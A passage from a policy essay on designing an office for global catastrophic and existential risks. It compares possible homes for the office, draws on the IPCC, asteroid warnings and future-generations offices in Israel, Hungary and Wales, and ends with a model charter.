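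How much each test matters depends on the office's job. Independence matters most for a global assessment, because people in many countries have to trust the estimates. To coordinate national agencies, an office mainly needs influence over departments and enough staff to work with them.

| Test | Weight for a global assessment | Weight for coordinating national agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.10 | 0.35 |
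| Resources | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Independence | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Representation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Answerability | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Durability | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total out of 5. For a global assessment, the UN office gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 3.2.

| Home | Global assessment | Coordinating national agencies |
|---|---|---|
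| US executive office | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| UN Secretariat office | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Independent institute | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| National parliamentary commissioner | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The UN ranks first for assessment and the US executive office ranks first for coordination, based on the same scores with different weights. The US office moves from joint last in assessment to first in coordination because access and resources count for 65% of the coordination total but only 20% of the assessment total.

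The UN's lead depends on two scores that may be too high. If a Secretary-General shelved reports that offended powerful governments, independence would deserve a 2. If the office existed only by the Secretary-General's decision, a successor could close it, and durability would also deserve a 2. With both changes, the UN's total falls to 2.5 and the commissioner comes first with 2.8. Lowering durability alone produces a tie, so the UN office's supporters have good reason to seek a General Assembly resolution.

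These totals have serious limits. Two sensible people could easily differ by a point on any score, and one point on independence moves the assessment total by 0.3, which is most of the gap between first and second place. The tests also overlap, since a government that can close an office can usually silence it too. Anyone who already has a favourite can also choose weights that make it win.

Adding up the scores also lets a strength make up for a disqualifying weakness. For example, an office that the president can silence is the wrong body to audit the president, however well funded it is. One remedy is to reject any home that scores 1 on a test the job depends on. If representation is essential for a global assessment, that rule leaves only the UN. Representation shouldn't be required for coordination, because American departments can plan together for a pandemic without a foreign vote.

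The scores are most useful for finding the specific points on which people disagree. For example, someone who wants an independent institute to make the global assessment could argue that independence should count for more, but it would need about 65% of the weight for the institute to tie with the UN, if the other weights shrank in proportion. They could also argue that the UN deserves a lower score.

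### How the climate panel divides science from politics

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has nearly four decades of experience in sharing an assessment between scientists and governments. It does no research of its own. Hundreds of experts summarise what others have published, and the member governments approve the result. The rules in IPCC (2018) divide the work roughly as follows:

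1. A meeting of experts drafts an outline. The governments decide whether they want the report, and settle its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group make the selection and can add experts whom nobody nominated.
3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
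5. The authors finish the report, while the working group's co-chairs take charge of a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the summary in writing.
6. Governments meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.
7. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

Governments that accept the full report agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, according to the panel's fact sheet, IPCC (2024). Approving the summary means agreeing to its exact words. The authors may then change the full report to make it consistent with the summary, but they must list the changes in writing.

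*The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation, describes the approval meeting. Staff project the summary, about 30 pages long, on a screen at the front of the hall. The report's authors sit on a podium and judge whether each change a government wants is consistent with the report. In-person meetings usually last about five days, and most run through at least one night.

De Pryck and Hulme (2022) explain in *Governmental Approval* that a passage is settled once no delegate asks to speak. If governments cannot agree on a sentence, the chair sends them to a smaller group, usually led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still disagree, the summary can record the different views in a footnote, or they can agree to delete the passage.

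The authors also have some power, because a summary that its own scientists disowned would be worth little. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative and reached agreement the next day.

### What approval costs in candour and speed

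Governments take part in approving the summary because they will have to deal with its consequences. Governments that have agreed to a finding have a harder time disputing it in climate negotiations. Many of their comments also make the text clearer. But the approval process gives them a chance to weaken findings that could hurt their interests.

In 2014 several governments did not want the summary to include a graph of emissions by countries' income, or a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both subjects mattered in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some frustrated authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. In 2023, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*, Saudi Arabia resisted Finland's suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

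Some of the loss happens before the meeting. De Pryck and Hulme report that authors look for sentences that a government will refuse to accept, and may censor themselves. Readers who compare the final summary with the earlier drafts, which the IPCC publishes, won't see anything the authors were afraid to write.

Approving a report does not commit a government to much, either. In 2018 the first Trump administration approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked the panel to record that this did not mean the United States endorsed all the findings.

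Governments also have unequal influence over the wording. About 100 attend a typical approval session, but *The Politics of Approval* counts only about 30 as active participants. Most countries send one delegate, who cannot attend two small groups at once or work through several nights without sleep. The 2023 session ended 49 hours late, according to IISD, a research organisation that covers the meetings. Third World Network reported that most delegates from developing countries had left by then. The panel therefore represents poor countries less well than its formal rule of one country, one voice suggests.

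The process is also slow, producing a set of major reports every five to seven years. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* shows that governments took seven months to settle the timetable in the panel's first cycle and between one and two years in each of the next five. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed on its timetable. On 4 December 2026 they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

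European countries, small islands and many of the poorest states want all three main reports ready for a review of the Paris Agreement in late 2028, while India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) quotes Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, as saying that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Her concern is reasonable, since authors are unpaid and scientists in poor countries often struggle to publish in time. But some of the countries asking for delay also sell oil, and would face less pressure in 2028 if the reports came out later.

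The separation of roles has limited the damage. The authors have kept writing while governments argue about the timetable. UA.News reports that nearly 120 of the 664 authors promised in October to carry on (*IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*). In 2025, governments failed for the first time to agree on a summary of the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook, partly because of a fight over fossil fuels, but the scientists' full report still came out (eNCA, *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*). Governments should therefore not be able to block the full findings by refusing to approve a summary.

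### A similar panel for global catastrophic risks

Supporters of an Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR) want to extend the model used for climate change to every danger that could destroy civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The UN General Assembly would create the panel. One working group would report on particular risks, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and supervolcanoes. A second would study problems these risks share, including how to forecast rare events and how one disaster might lead to another.

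Volunteer experts would write each report in about a year, with help from a small paid staff. Each team would have two leaders, one from a developing economy and one from a developed one. Reviewers would then spend several months on the draft before governments commented on a second version. A report would probably take about two years in all. That is faster than the climate panel's reports but still slow for AI, on which the UN's new scientific panel will report every year.

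The IPGCR would differ from the climate panel (IPCC) in three main ways. Its authors would describe their disagreements and discuss unlikely outcomes, without having to reach a consensus. They would also recommend policies, which the IPCC avoids. Governments would vote remotely, and 90% approval would be enough to pass the findings, each section of the technical summary and each line of the summary for policymakers.

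The 90% rule would remove the single-country veto. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 would have to vote no to block a line. UA.News reports that about a dozen developing countries and Russia want the later climate timetable, so they would have lost such a vote.

However, starting a report would also require approval from 90% of the governments that voted within a month. If only 100 voted, 11 could block it. A report on nuclear war would be an obvious target, and NATO's 32 members could block one even if every other country voted in favour.

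Policy recommendations would add to the difficulty. Governments already fight over climate summaries that are supposed to be neutral about policy. They would fight harder over a recommendation to take missiles off high alert or limit the training of AI models. The authors might leave out such recommendations because they expect that fight.

The panel would also have less to work with than its climate counterpart, because climate scientists publish most of what they know, while much of the important information about weapons, dangerous pathogens and advanced AI is secret. The IPGCR would review published work and do no research of its own, so some of its estimates would rest on incomplete evidence. It should say so beside each of those estimates, and could ask governments what they are willing to declassify.

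Some critics fear that a panel modelled on the IPCC would make catastrophic risk as divisive as climate change, because many voters now resent international experts. Supporters reply that the IPCC did not cause the division over climate, and that even opponents of climate policy often accept its basic findings. They also point to a similar panel on biodiversity, created in 2012, which has caused little public anger, though the critics answer that few voters care about biodiversity. Neither side has strong evidence, but a panel that only estimates dangers seems less likely to cause division than one that tells countries what to do.

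The IPGCR should therefore let its scientists publish their findings and summary without a government vote. Governments could vote on recommendations in a separate document that shows which ones failed and who opposed them. De Pryck and Hulme mention a related idea from other researchers, which is to move the most political climate questions into processes free of government influence. Governments would feel less ownership of findings they hadn't approved, but a catastrophic risk assessment has little value if the governments that create the risks can edit it.

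### How asteroid defence divides the work

Astronomers and space agencies already divide work on one existential risk, asteroid impacts, between national and international bodies. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office pays for observatories that search for dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA chairs, gathers observations from around the world and warns governments. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which the European Space Agency chairs, considers how to respond. IFLScience's *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat* dates both groups to 2014. The UN endorses them but does not run the telescopes.

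The groups tested this arrangement on asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile found on 27 December 2024. According to ESA, both groups must act if an asteroid is probably more than 50 metres wide and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. An asteroid that size could devastate a city, though it would not threaten civilisation.

The asteroid passed the threshold thirty-three days after its discovery. On 29 January 2025, the warning network's coordinating officer, at NASA, notified the chair of the planning group and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3%, using calculations from NASA, ESA and a third group. It also described a path of possible impact sites across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa.

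The planning group met in late January and early February. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, it decided to keep watching because it was too early to plan a mission. Meanwhile, the estimate rose and then fell sharply. IFLScience gives the figure for 12 February, the encyclopedia article *2024 YR4* gives the peak, and Sky at Night Magazine gives the next three figures.

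| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 12 February | 2.1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

It is normal for the estimated probability of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly fall. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide band of space that includes the Earth. New observations narrow the band. As long as the Earth is still inside the band, it takes up a larger share of it, and the probability rises. Once the band no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops almost to zero.

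IAWN ended the alert on 24 February, 26 days after the first notice, with its *Final Notification* (2025). Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid because it could still hit the Moon. NASA and ESA ruled that out on 5 March 2026, using observations from the James Webb Space Telescope (IAWN, *2024 YR4*).

Several features of this system would suit an existential risk office. The groups had agreed on the threshold beforehand, so nobody had to decide under pressure whether 1.3% was high enough for a warning. A named official had to send the notice to other named officials. More than one team did the calculation. The network published the estimate as it rose, which probably made people more willing to believe it when it fell.

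Other risks would be harder to handle this way, because an AI company or a weapons laboratory may want to hide the facts that would trigger a warning. Experts also cannot calculate a precise daily probability of an engineered pandemic. They could agree on simpler triggers, such as a laboratory creating the first self-replicating mirror cell, or an AI system giving a novice reliable instructions for making a pathogen. Governments would still have to require laboratories and companies to report these events.

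The asteroid groups also never faced the hardest decision, because the probability of impact stopped rising before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft and order its launch. The planning group can advise on such a mission but cannot order it. A failed attempt to push an asteroid aside can move the point of impact from one country to another. Most countries on the possible path have no spacecraft that could do the job, so they would have had to rely on NASA, ESA or another agency.

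The system also depends heavily on NASA's money, and the UN's endorsement would not replace that money if Congress cut it. Still, dividing the work has let the world benefit from American resources without giving the US government sole control of the warning. ESA made its own calculation and could have contradicted NASA in public.

### A network of national risk officers

Governments could also cooperate on existential risk without a new world body by linking the chief risk officers who oversee each country's preparations. CSER's paper on British resilience proposes yearly meetings of these officers and describes how such a network might grow. Britain would first reform its own system and share the design with others. It would then work out a light set of shared procedures with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand. Those procedures could lead to a treaty, backed by a series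 of Security Council resolutions.

The meetings would be cheap, and the officers, unlike UN staff, would have the power to ask questions inside their own governments. They could find out why some countries coped better with Covid-19, or discover that one country had planned for a danger that all the others had missed.

To compare their assessments, the officers would have to agree on what to measure. The British assessment in 2021 covered only the next two years, whereas the American law calls for estimates over 30 years. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years and a 26% chance within 30. Two governments could therefore agree on the yearly risk and still publish figures that differed by a factor of 13. The network should first choose a common period and a common list of hazards.

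The main problem is that few of these officers exist. According to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer*, *Future Proof*, a 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, called on governments to create them. Five years later, British peers were still asking their government for a similar post. A network of three or four rich countries could share information but could not represent the world.

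Each officer would also work for a government that keeps secrets. An American officer could hardly tell a Chinese colleague how an American AI system might fail, even if sharing this would make both countries safer. The network would work best on dangers that no member wants to exploit, such as volcanic eruptions, natural pandemics and failed harvests. A UN office or independent scientists would have to lead the work on nuclear weapons and AI, and invite the officers to correct errors in that work.

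### Whether anyone would be responsible

A divided system could leave everyone with an excuse. The UN could blame governments for ignoring its warnings, governments could blame scientists for being vague, and scientists could say they only give advice. CSER's paper makes a similar argument about Britain, warning that without a single point of accountability, a government may do nothing in the first days of a new threat, when action matters most.

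The examples suggest that dividing work does the most harm when many parties share one decision. All the IPCC's member governments have to agree on the timetable, so each can delay it and none has to answer for the delay. The asteroid groups also divided their work, but one group was responsible for each task. If the notice about 2024 YR4 had gone out late, it would have been clear that the warning network was at fault.

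An arrangement for existential risks could follow the same principle, with one body answerable for each task and another to check it.

| Task | Who answers for it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the risks worldwide and issue warnings | UN assessment office | Member states and outside scientists |
| Assign each risk to a minister and make departments cooperate | National chief risk officer | Parliamentary commissioner |
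| Reduce a particular risk | The minister in charge of it | Chief risk officer |
| Audit the country's preparations | Parliamentary commissioner | A committee of parliament |
| Look for neglected dangers and challenge official estimates | Universities, academies and independent institutes | One another |

Suppose scientists at a university discover a way to make a virus more deadly. They tell the UN office, which publishes an assessment without the dangerous details. In each country with a chief risk officer, that officer gives the problem to the health minister. A year later, the commissioner reports that one health minister has done nothing. It is then clear who failed and who can ask for an explanation. If a single office were in charge of everything, the same people would estimate the risk, choose the response and judge the result, and they could hide a failure at any stage.

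Independent institutes are the weakest part of the plan, because nobody can require them to find anything. Having several helps, but the UN office should still look for new threats itself.

The objection is right that, under this plan, nobody would be responsible for making the whole world safer. If the UN office warned of a danger and the country that caused it refused to act, no official could overrule that country's government. A single office at the UN or in Washington would have the same problem, since neither could give orders to a laboratory in China or Russia.

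## Founding terms that keep the office alive and answerable

Dividing the work between several bodies helps only if each of them keeps operating. Politicians can usually stop an office without abolishing it, by leaving its top post empty, moving its staff elsewhere or ignoring its advice. Founders can make these tactics harder to use, though every protective clause also has drawbacks.

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each created an office to speak for people not yet born. Israel's office closed, Hungary's lost most of its staff, and the Welsh one has survived with weak powers. All three worked on problems that governments find easy to postpone, though none dealt mainly with extinction.

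### Appointment, removal and length of term

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee, held the post for five years. The commissioner could comment on bills in twelve fields, including health, the economy and technology, and committees had to give the office reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Shoham's office dealt with 273 matters, 93 of them bills, according to the Knesset House Committee's *פרוטוקול מס' 127* (2010), the transcript of a hearing on whether to abolish the post.

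The founding law, which the Knesset Commission for Future Generations published in English, protected the commissioner well against dismissal. The Speaker could remove the commissioner only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious crime, and only with a committee's agreement. But after Shoham's term as commissioner ended in 2006, the Knesset never chose a successor, as Akerman and Garma recount in a policy paper for Reichman University. The Knesset also moved or dismissed some of the staff.

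The law gave the Speaker 45 days to replace a commissioner who left early, and required a staff member to stand in in the meantime. But when a commissioner's term ended normally, the deadline applied only "if at all possible", and nothing happened if the Speaker missed it.

Moshe Gafni, one of the two sponsors of the bill to abolish the post, then used the vacancy as an argument for repeal. He told the hearing in November 2010 that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty. The Knesset repealed the law the following month. Five Knesset members proposed a new commission in a 2021 bill, and Akerman and Garma have since called for one under the prime minister.

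Founders should decide what happens if the people who appoint the head do nothing. In Israel, three members of the Knesset and three academics had to recommend at least two candidates and report how many of the six supported each. A charter could add that if no one is appointed within 45 days, the candidate with the most support takes office. Politicians could then no longer block an appointment by delaying it, but they might get someone they dislike, so they should be able to reject one list of candidates if they publish their reasons.

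The head should serve a single long term. Israel's commissioner could serve again if the Speaker agreed, which gave the commissioner a reason to please the Speaker. The Welsh commissioner serves seven years and cannot be reappointed. But a poor appointee can then stay in office for seven years, so the grounds for removal should include serious neglect of duty, which Israel's law omitted. An independent panel, not the government, should decide whether neglect has occurred.

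### Mandate and definition

Yariv Levin, the other sponsor of the Israeli repeal, objected to an unelected official with a grand title announcing what was good for future generations, though not to information about the future itself. Elected members who disagreed would start the public argument at a disadvantage, which Levin compared to arguing with the oracle of Delphi. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) also gives cost as a reason for the closure, along with members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

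Supporters replied that the commissioner's advice was not binding. They added that the Knesset's research centre, which Levin preferred, answered members' questions but could not raise neglected issues itself. After the repeal, the centre took over the commission's research but not its power to make recommendations.

Levin's objection is fairly strong for decisions about a pension age or a railway line, where people disagree mainly over values, but much weaker for estimates of the chance of a pandemic. An existential risk office can avoid some of this hostility by dealing only with extreme risks and publishing its estimates separately from its recommendations. A narrow office will have fewer natural allies, though, and may overlook slow problems that make a catastrophe more likely.

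The definition should also keep the office out of arguments about which futures are desirable. The charter could use Boyd and Wilson's threshold of a tenth of humanity, and require the office to compare dangers by the Global Priorities Project's three measures: how many people an event would affect, how badly, and how likely it is. This definition would leave the study of permanent tyranny mostly to outside researchers.

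### Staff and money

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in May 2008. By that December the office had about 40 people. It handled complaints about the environment and had full access to official information. CONVERGE, a research project on sustainability, judged that the office had only limited influence on legislation, but credited it with many investigations and opposing the privatisation of public water services.

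On 1 January 2012, a new law merged the offices of Hungary's four independent ombudsmen under a single commissioner. Fülöp, the ombudsman for future generations, became a deputy with a staff of four and resigned that year. The merged office's *Annual report 2012* describes the deputies as professional advisers without independent powers of investigation.

Hungary's Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds vote (Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, *The Role of the Ombudsman*). That rule gave little protection, because the governing party, Fidesz, had won two-thirds of the seats in 2010. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, describes the weakening of the commissioner's independence as part of a wider attack on checks and balances. It also notes that the government kept merging specialised bodies into the commissioner's office.

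No founding clause can protect the office from a majority that can rewrite the constitution. But a charter can make it harder to hide a merger or a large staff cut by requiring a separate public vote first. This requirement would also hinder sensible mergers, which small countries sometimes need.

The budget needs similar protection. Israel's commissioner had a separate line in the Knesset's budget, but the law guaranteed no amount. Ministers fund the Welsh commissioner, and an accounting rule prevents the office from saving any of that money for formal reviews of public bodies. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, calls this "unacceptable". The committee wants the parliament to consider appointing and funding the commissioner itself.

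An existential risk office should have a budget fixed for five years and be allowed to carry over part of what it does not spend. Five years is long enough to hire specialists and outlast most political quarrels. The money would not be available for emergencies elsewhere. A later parliament could still take it back, as Congress did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, but it would at least have to do so openly.

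### Secret material and publication

Israel's commissioner could require ministries, local councils and state companies to provide documents. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over any part that was safe to disclose. That exception did little harm to an office that worked on pensions and beaches, but in an existential risk office it would cover most of what the staff needed to know about weapons.

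A national office should have some staff with security clearance, and a judge should decide disputes when a ministry refuses to share secret information with them. The office could publish the number of refusals by each ministry. But giving more people access to secrets makes leaks more likely, and the government could keep out an analyst it doesn't want by refusing clearance. A rule requiring disclosure would not work at the UN, where states share secrets only if they choose to.

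The duty to publish prevents a government from suppressing a report. The charter should set a yearly publication date, let the head of the office decide the text, and allow the office to withhold only details that would help someone cause a catastrophe. It should also require the office to publish its methods. Boyd and Wilson mention that opponents took New Zealand's Climate Change Commission to court in 2021 over an alleged calculation error. Publishing the methods makes such lawsuits easier to bring, but it also lets outsiders find real errors early.

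Timing can increase a report's influence. The Welsh commissioner's next major report will come out in 2029, a year before the next election, so parties will have time to use it in their manifestos.

### The duty to respond

Britain has the best-known example of a duty to respond. The Climate Change Act 2008 set up the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, and fixed a cycle of advice and reply:

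1. The committee recommends a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on the country's emissions over five years.
2. The government proposes a limit to Parliament. If it departs from the committee's figure, it has to publish its reasons.
3. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year.
4. The government replies to the report's points by 15 October.

In December 2020 the committee advised a limit that would cut emissions by 78% from their 1990 level by 2035. The government accepted the figure in April 2021 and made it law in June. The committee also advised against any net increase in airport capacity. The government rejected that advice in its 2022 aviation strategy, which relied on cleaner fuels and aircraft to let airports grow. In January 2025 a new government backed a third runway at Heathrow.

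The Act did not force either government to obey. It did make them explain themselves by a date that everyone knew in advance.

Courts can add pressure on a government where the law sets a target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the UK government's climate plans did not meet its duties under the Climate Change Act. A judge could order a minister to answer an existential risk office, but could hardly decide whether the answer was wise. No law limits the risk of extinction, and nobody could measure that risk well enough to enforce a limit.

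Wales requires public bodies to respond to its future generations commissioner, though the duty isn't tied to a target. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, the commissioner can review how a public body takes account of the long term, require information and make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same end. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot fine a public body or cancel its decisions.

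The results are mixed. The commissioner's office cost about £1.5 million a year in its early years. It gave advice 492 times in its latest reporting year, and it reports in *a year of impact powering change* that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of its 2025 recommendations. The Welsh parliament's committee found wide agreement that the commissioner was good value for money, but also that value was hard to measure. It warned that the Act's "lack of teeth" could damage public trust. *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), a news release from the parliament, says that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking.

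The committee suggested letting the commissioner start legal challenges against public bodies. That power might suit a parliamentary commissioner who audits a country's preparations. An assessment office should not have it, because departments would be slower to share information with an office that might sue them.

An election can also make a government's reply out of date. In March 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) published its response to each of the 46 recommendations addressed to it. Voters chose a new parliament two months later. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales planned to ask the new government for updated answers by 1 November, according to the commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). A charter should require every new government to reply again within six months.

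Governments can also meet a duty to respond by making vague promises, so the reply should accept or reject each recommendation, name the person responsible and give a date for action. The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011) applies a small version of this rule to Hungary's merged office, requiring the commissioner to open a case when a deputy proposes one or tell parliament why not. At the UN, the General Assembly could require the Secretariat to reply but could only invite governments to do so. The office could publish a list of governments that did not reply.

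Writing replies takes up officials' time, so the office should limit itself to perhaps twenty recommendations a year.

### Outside audit and review date

An auditor can check whether an existential risk office met its deadlines, corrected its errors and examined every major risk, but cannot judge it by counting the catastrophes it prevented. The office should also forecast smaller events, such as outbreaks or laboratory accidents, one to five years ahead. After a decade, the results would be enough to show whether its forecasters tend to exaggerate. Staff might choose easy questions, so the auditor should set some of the questions.

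In Wales, the Auditor General and the Future Generations Commissioner both report on how public bodies apply the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The Welsh government rejected one of the Auditor General's recommendations on spending to prevent problems, and a committee of the Welsh parliament asked it to reconsider. Governments should therefore have to answer the auditor too.

A review date gives critics a way to change the office without closing it. At the Israeli hearing in 2010, Shoham offered to give up the commissioner's power to delay bills. Nitzan Horowitz, a Knesset member who opposed the repeal, suggested shrinking the staff and letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner. These concessions might have saved the office a few years earlier, but by 2010 it had no commissioner and little support.

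The charter should say that the office continues unless the legislature votes to change it. Under a sunset clause, which closes an office if nobody renews it, opponents could close the office by delaying the renewal vote. Regular reviews would still give them a chance to attack it. No clause can replace political support, and that support can fade. Britain's main parties all backed the Climate Change Act in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

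### Extra terms for an international office

An international office has to be in some country, and that country could put pressure on it by refusing visas, searching its premises or taxing its funds. A host-state agreement is a treaty or contract in which the host promises not to do these things. The United States signed one for the UN's headquarters in 1947, but it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An existential risk office should therefore have the right to hold meetings and store its records in a second country.

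The office's staff also need immunity from lawsuits over their official work. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, told a magazine that certain companies seemed to have influenced Malaysian courts. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune because he had made the remarks as part of his UN work. A staff member who says a company's AI model or laboratory is dangerous would need the same protection.

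Immunity can leave injured people without a remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. The office's staff should have immunity only for official acts, and an independent panel should be able to award compensation to people harmed by a careless false alarm.

The charter also needs a limit on any one funder's share. The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after the United States, its largest donor, decided to leave. With a limit of 20%, an office that costs $5.6 million a year could take no more than $1.12 million a year from any one source and would need at least five funders.

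The limit on each funder's share should apply to the approved budget, not to the money received. Otherwise, if one of five equal funders left, the other four would each be paying 25% and break the limit. A limit also means turning away generous donors, which could delay the opening. It doesn't ensure that funders pay, either. The UN has charged no member more than 22% of its regular budget since 2001, but it still ran out of cash. The office should therefore also keep a reserve worth six months' spending.

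### Spotting failure early

Israel's commission had no head for four years before the Knesset abolished it. Anyone could have seen the vacancy, but nobody had a duty to act on it. The outside auditor should publish a short list of warning signs every year, and any one of them should trigger a public hearing within 60 days.

| Warning sign | Earlier case | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant leadership | Israel, 2006 to 2010 | No permanent head for 45 days |
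| Loss of staff | Hungary, from about 40 people to 4 | A fall of a quarter in one year |
| Late reports | RAND's assessment, published ten months after the US deadline | 30 days late |
| Unanswered recommendations | Britain's postponed decision on a chief risk officer | One in ten without a clear answer by the deadline |
| Other agencies dropping the subject | No clear case, but the Global Priorities Project feared it | An agency cuts its work on extreme cases and cites the office |

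An office can show a warning sign and still be working. Britain's Climate Change Committee kept publishing its yearly reports under an interim chair from 2023 to 2025. That chair, the climate scientist Piers Forster, could do the whole job, whereas Israel's commission had no one to lead it.

The last sign is the hardest to see, because agencies seldom announce that they have stopped working on something. In its first year, the office should record how many people each agency assigns to extreme risks, how much it spends on them, and which exercises it runs. The auditor can then repeat the count. Agencies may have other reasons for cutting this work, so they should have a chance to explain the cuts at the hearing before anyone blames the office.

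### A model charter

This charter is for an office that assesses risks and issues warnings. "The assembly" means a national parliament or the UN General Assembly.

| Clause | Terms | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The office compares dangers that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, including everyone. It publishes estimates separately from recommendations. | Israeli legislators wanted facts but resented an official's opinions |
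| Appointment | A panel of politicians and scientists ranks at least two candidates. The assembly may reject one list, with reasons. If it does not choose within 45 days, the top candidate takes office. | Israel left the post empty from 2006 |
| Term and removal | The head serves seven years, once. The assembly may remove the head only if an independent panel finds misconduct, incapacity or serious neglect. A deputy with full powers fills any gap. | Wales has a single term; Britain's climate committee worked under an interim chair |
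| Money and staff | The assembly sets a five-year budget, and the office may carry over a tenth of it. Any merger, or a cut of more than a quarter of the staff, needs a separate public vote. | Hungary merged its office; Wales cannot save for reviews |
| Funders | An international office takes no more than 20% of its approved budget from one source and keeps six months' spending in reserve. | The WHO lost its largest donor |
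| Secret material | Cleared staff may read relevant national files. A judge settles refusals, and the office publishes their number. | Israeli ministers could refuse on security grounds |
| Publication | The head publishes findings and methods by 30 June each year, withholding only details that would help cause a catastrophe. | New Zealand's climate commission faced a lawsuit over its calculations |
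| Reply | Public bodies accept or reject each recommendation by 15 October, with reasons and a date for action. A new government replies again within six months. The UN office invites states to reply and lists those that do not. | Britain's climate cycle; the 2026 change of government in Wales |
| Audit | Outside auditors check forecasts, errors and deadlines every three years and report warning signs every year. The assembly holds a hearing within 60 days of any warning sign. | Welsh legislators found value for money hard to measure |
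| Review | The assembly reviews this charter every seven years. The office continues unless the assembly votes to change it. | Israel's supporters offered reforms only when repeal was near |
| Host and immunity | The host country guarantees visas and protects premises and records. Staff are immune for official acts only, and a panel hears claims for harm. | Arafat's visa, Cumaraswamy's lawsuits and cholera in Haiti |
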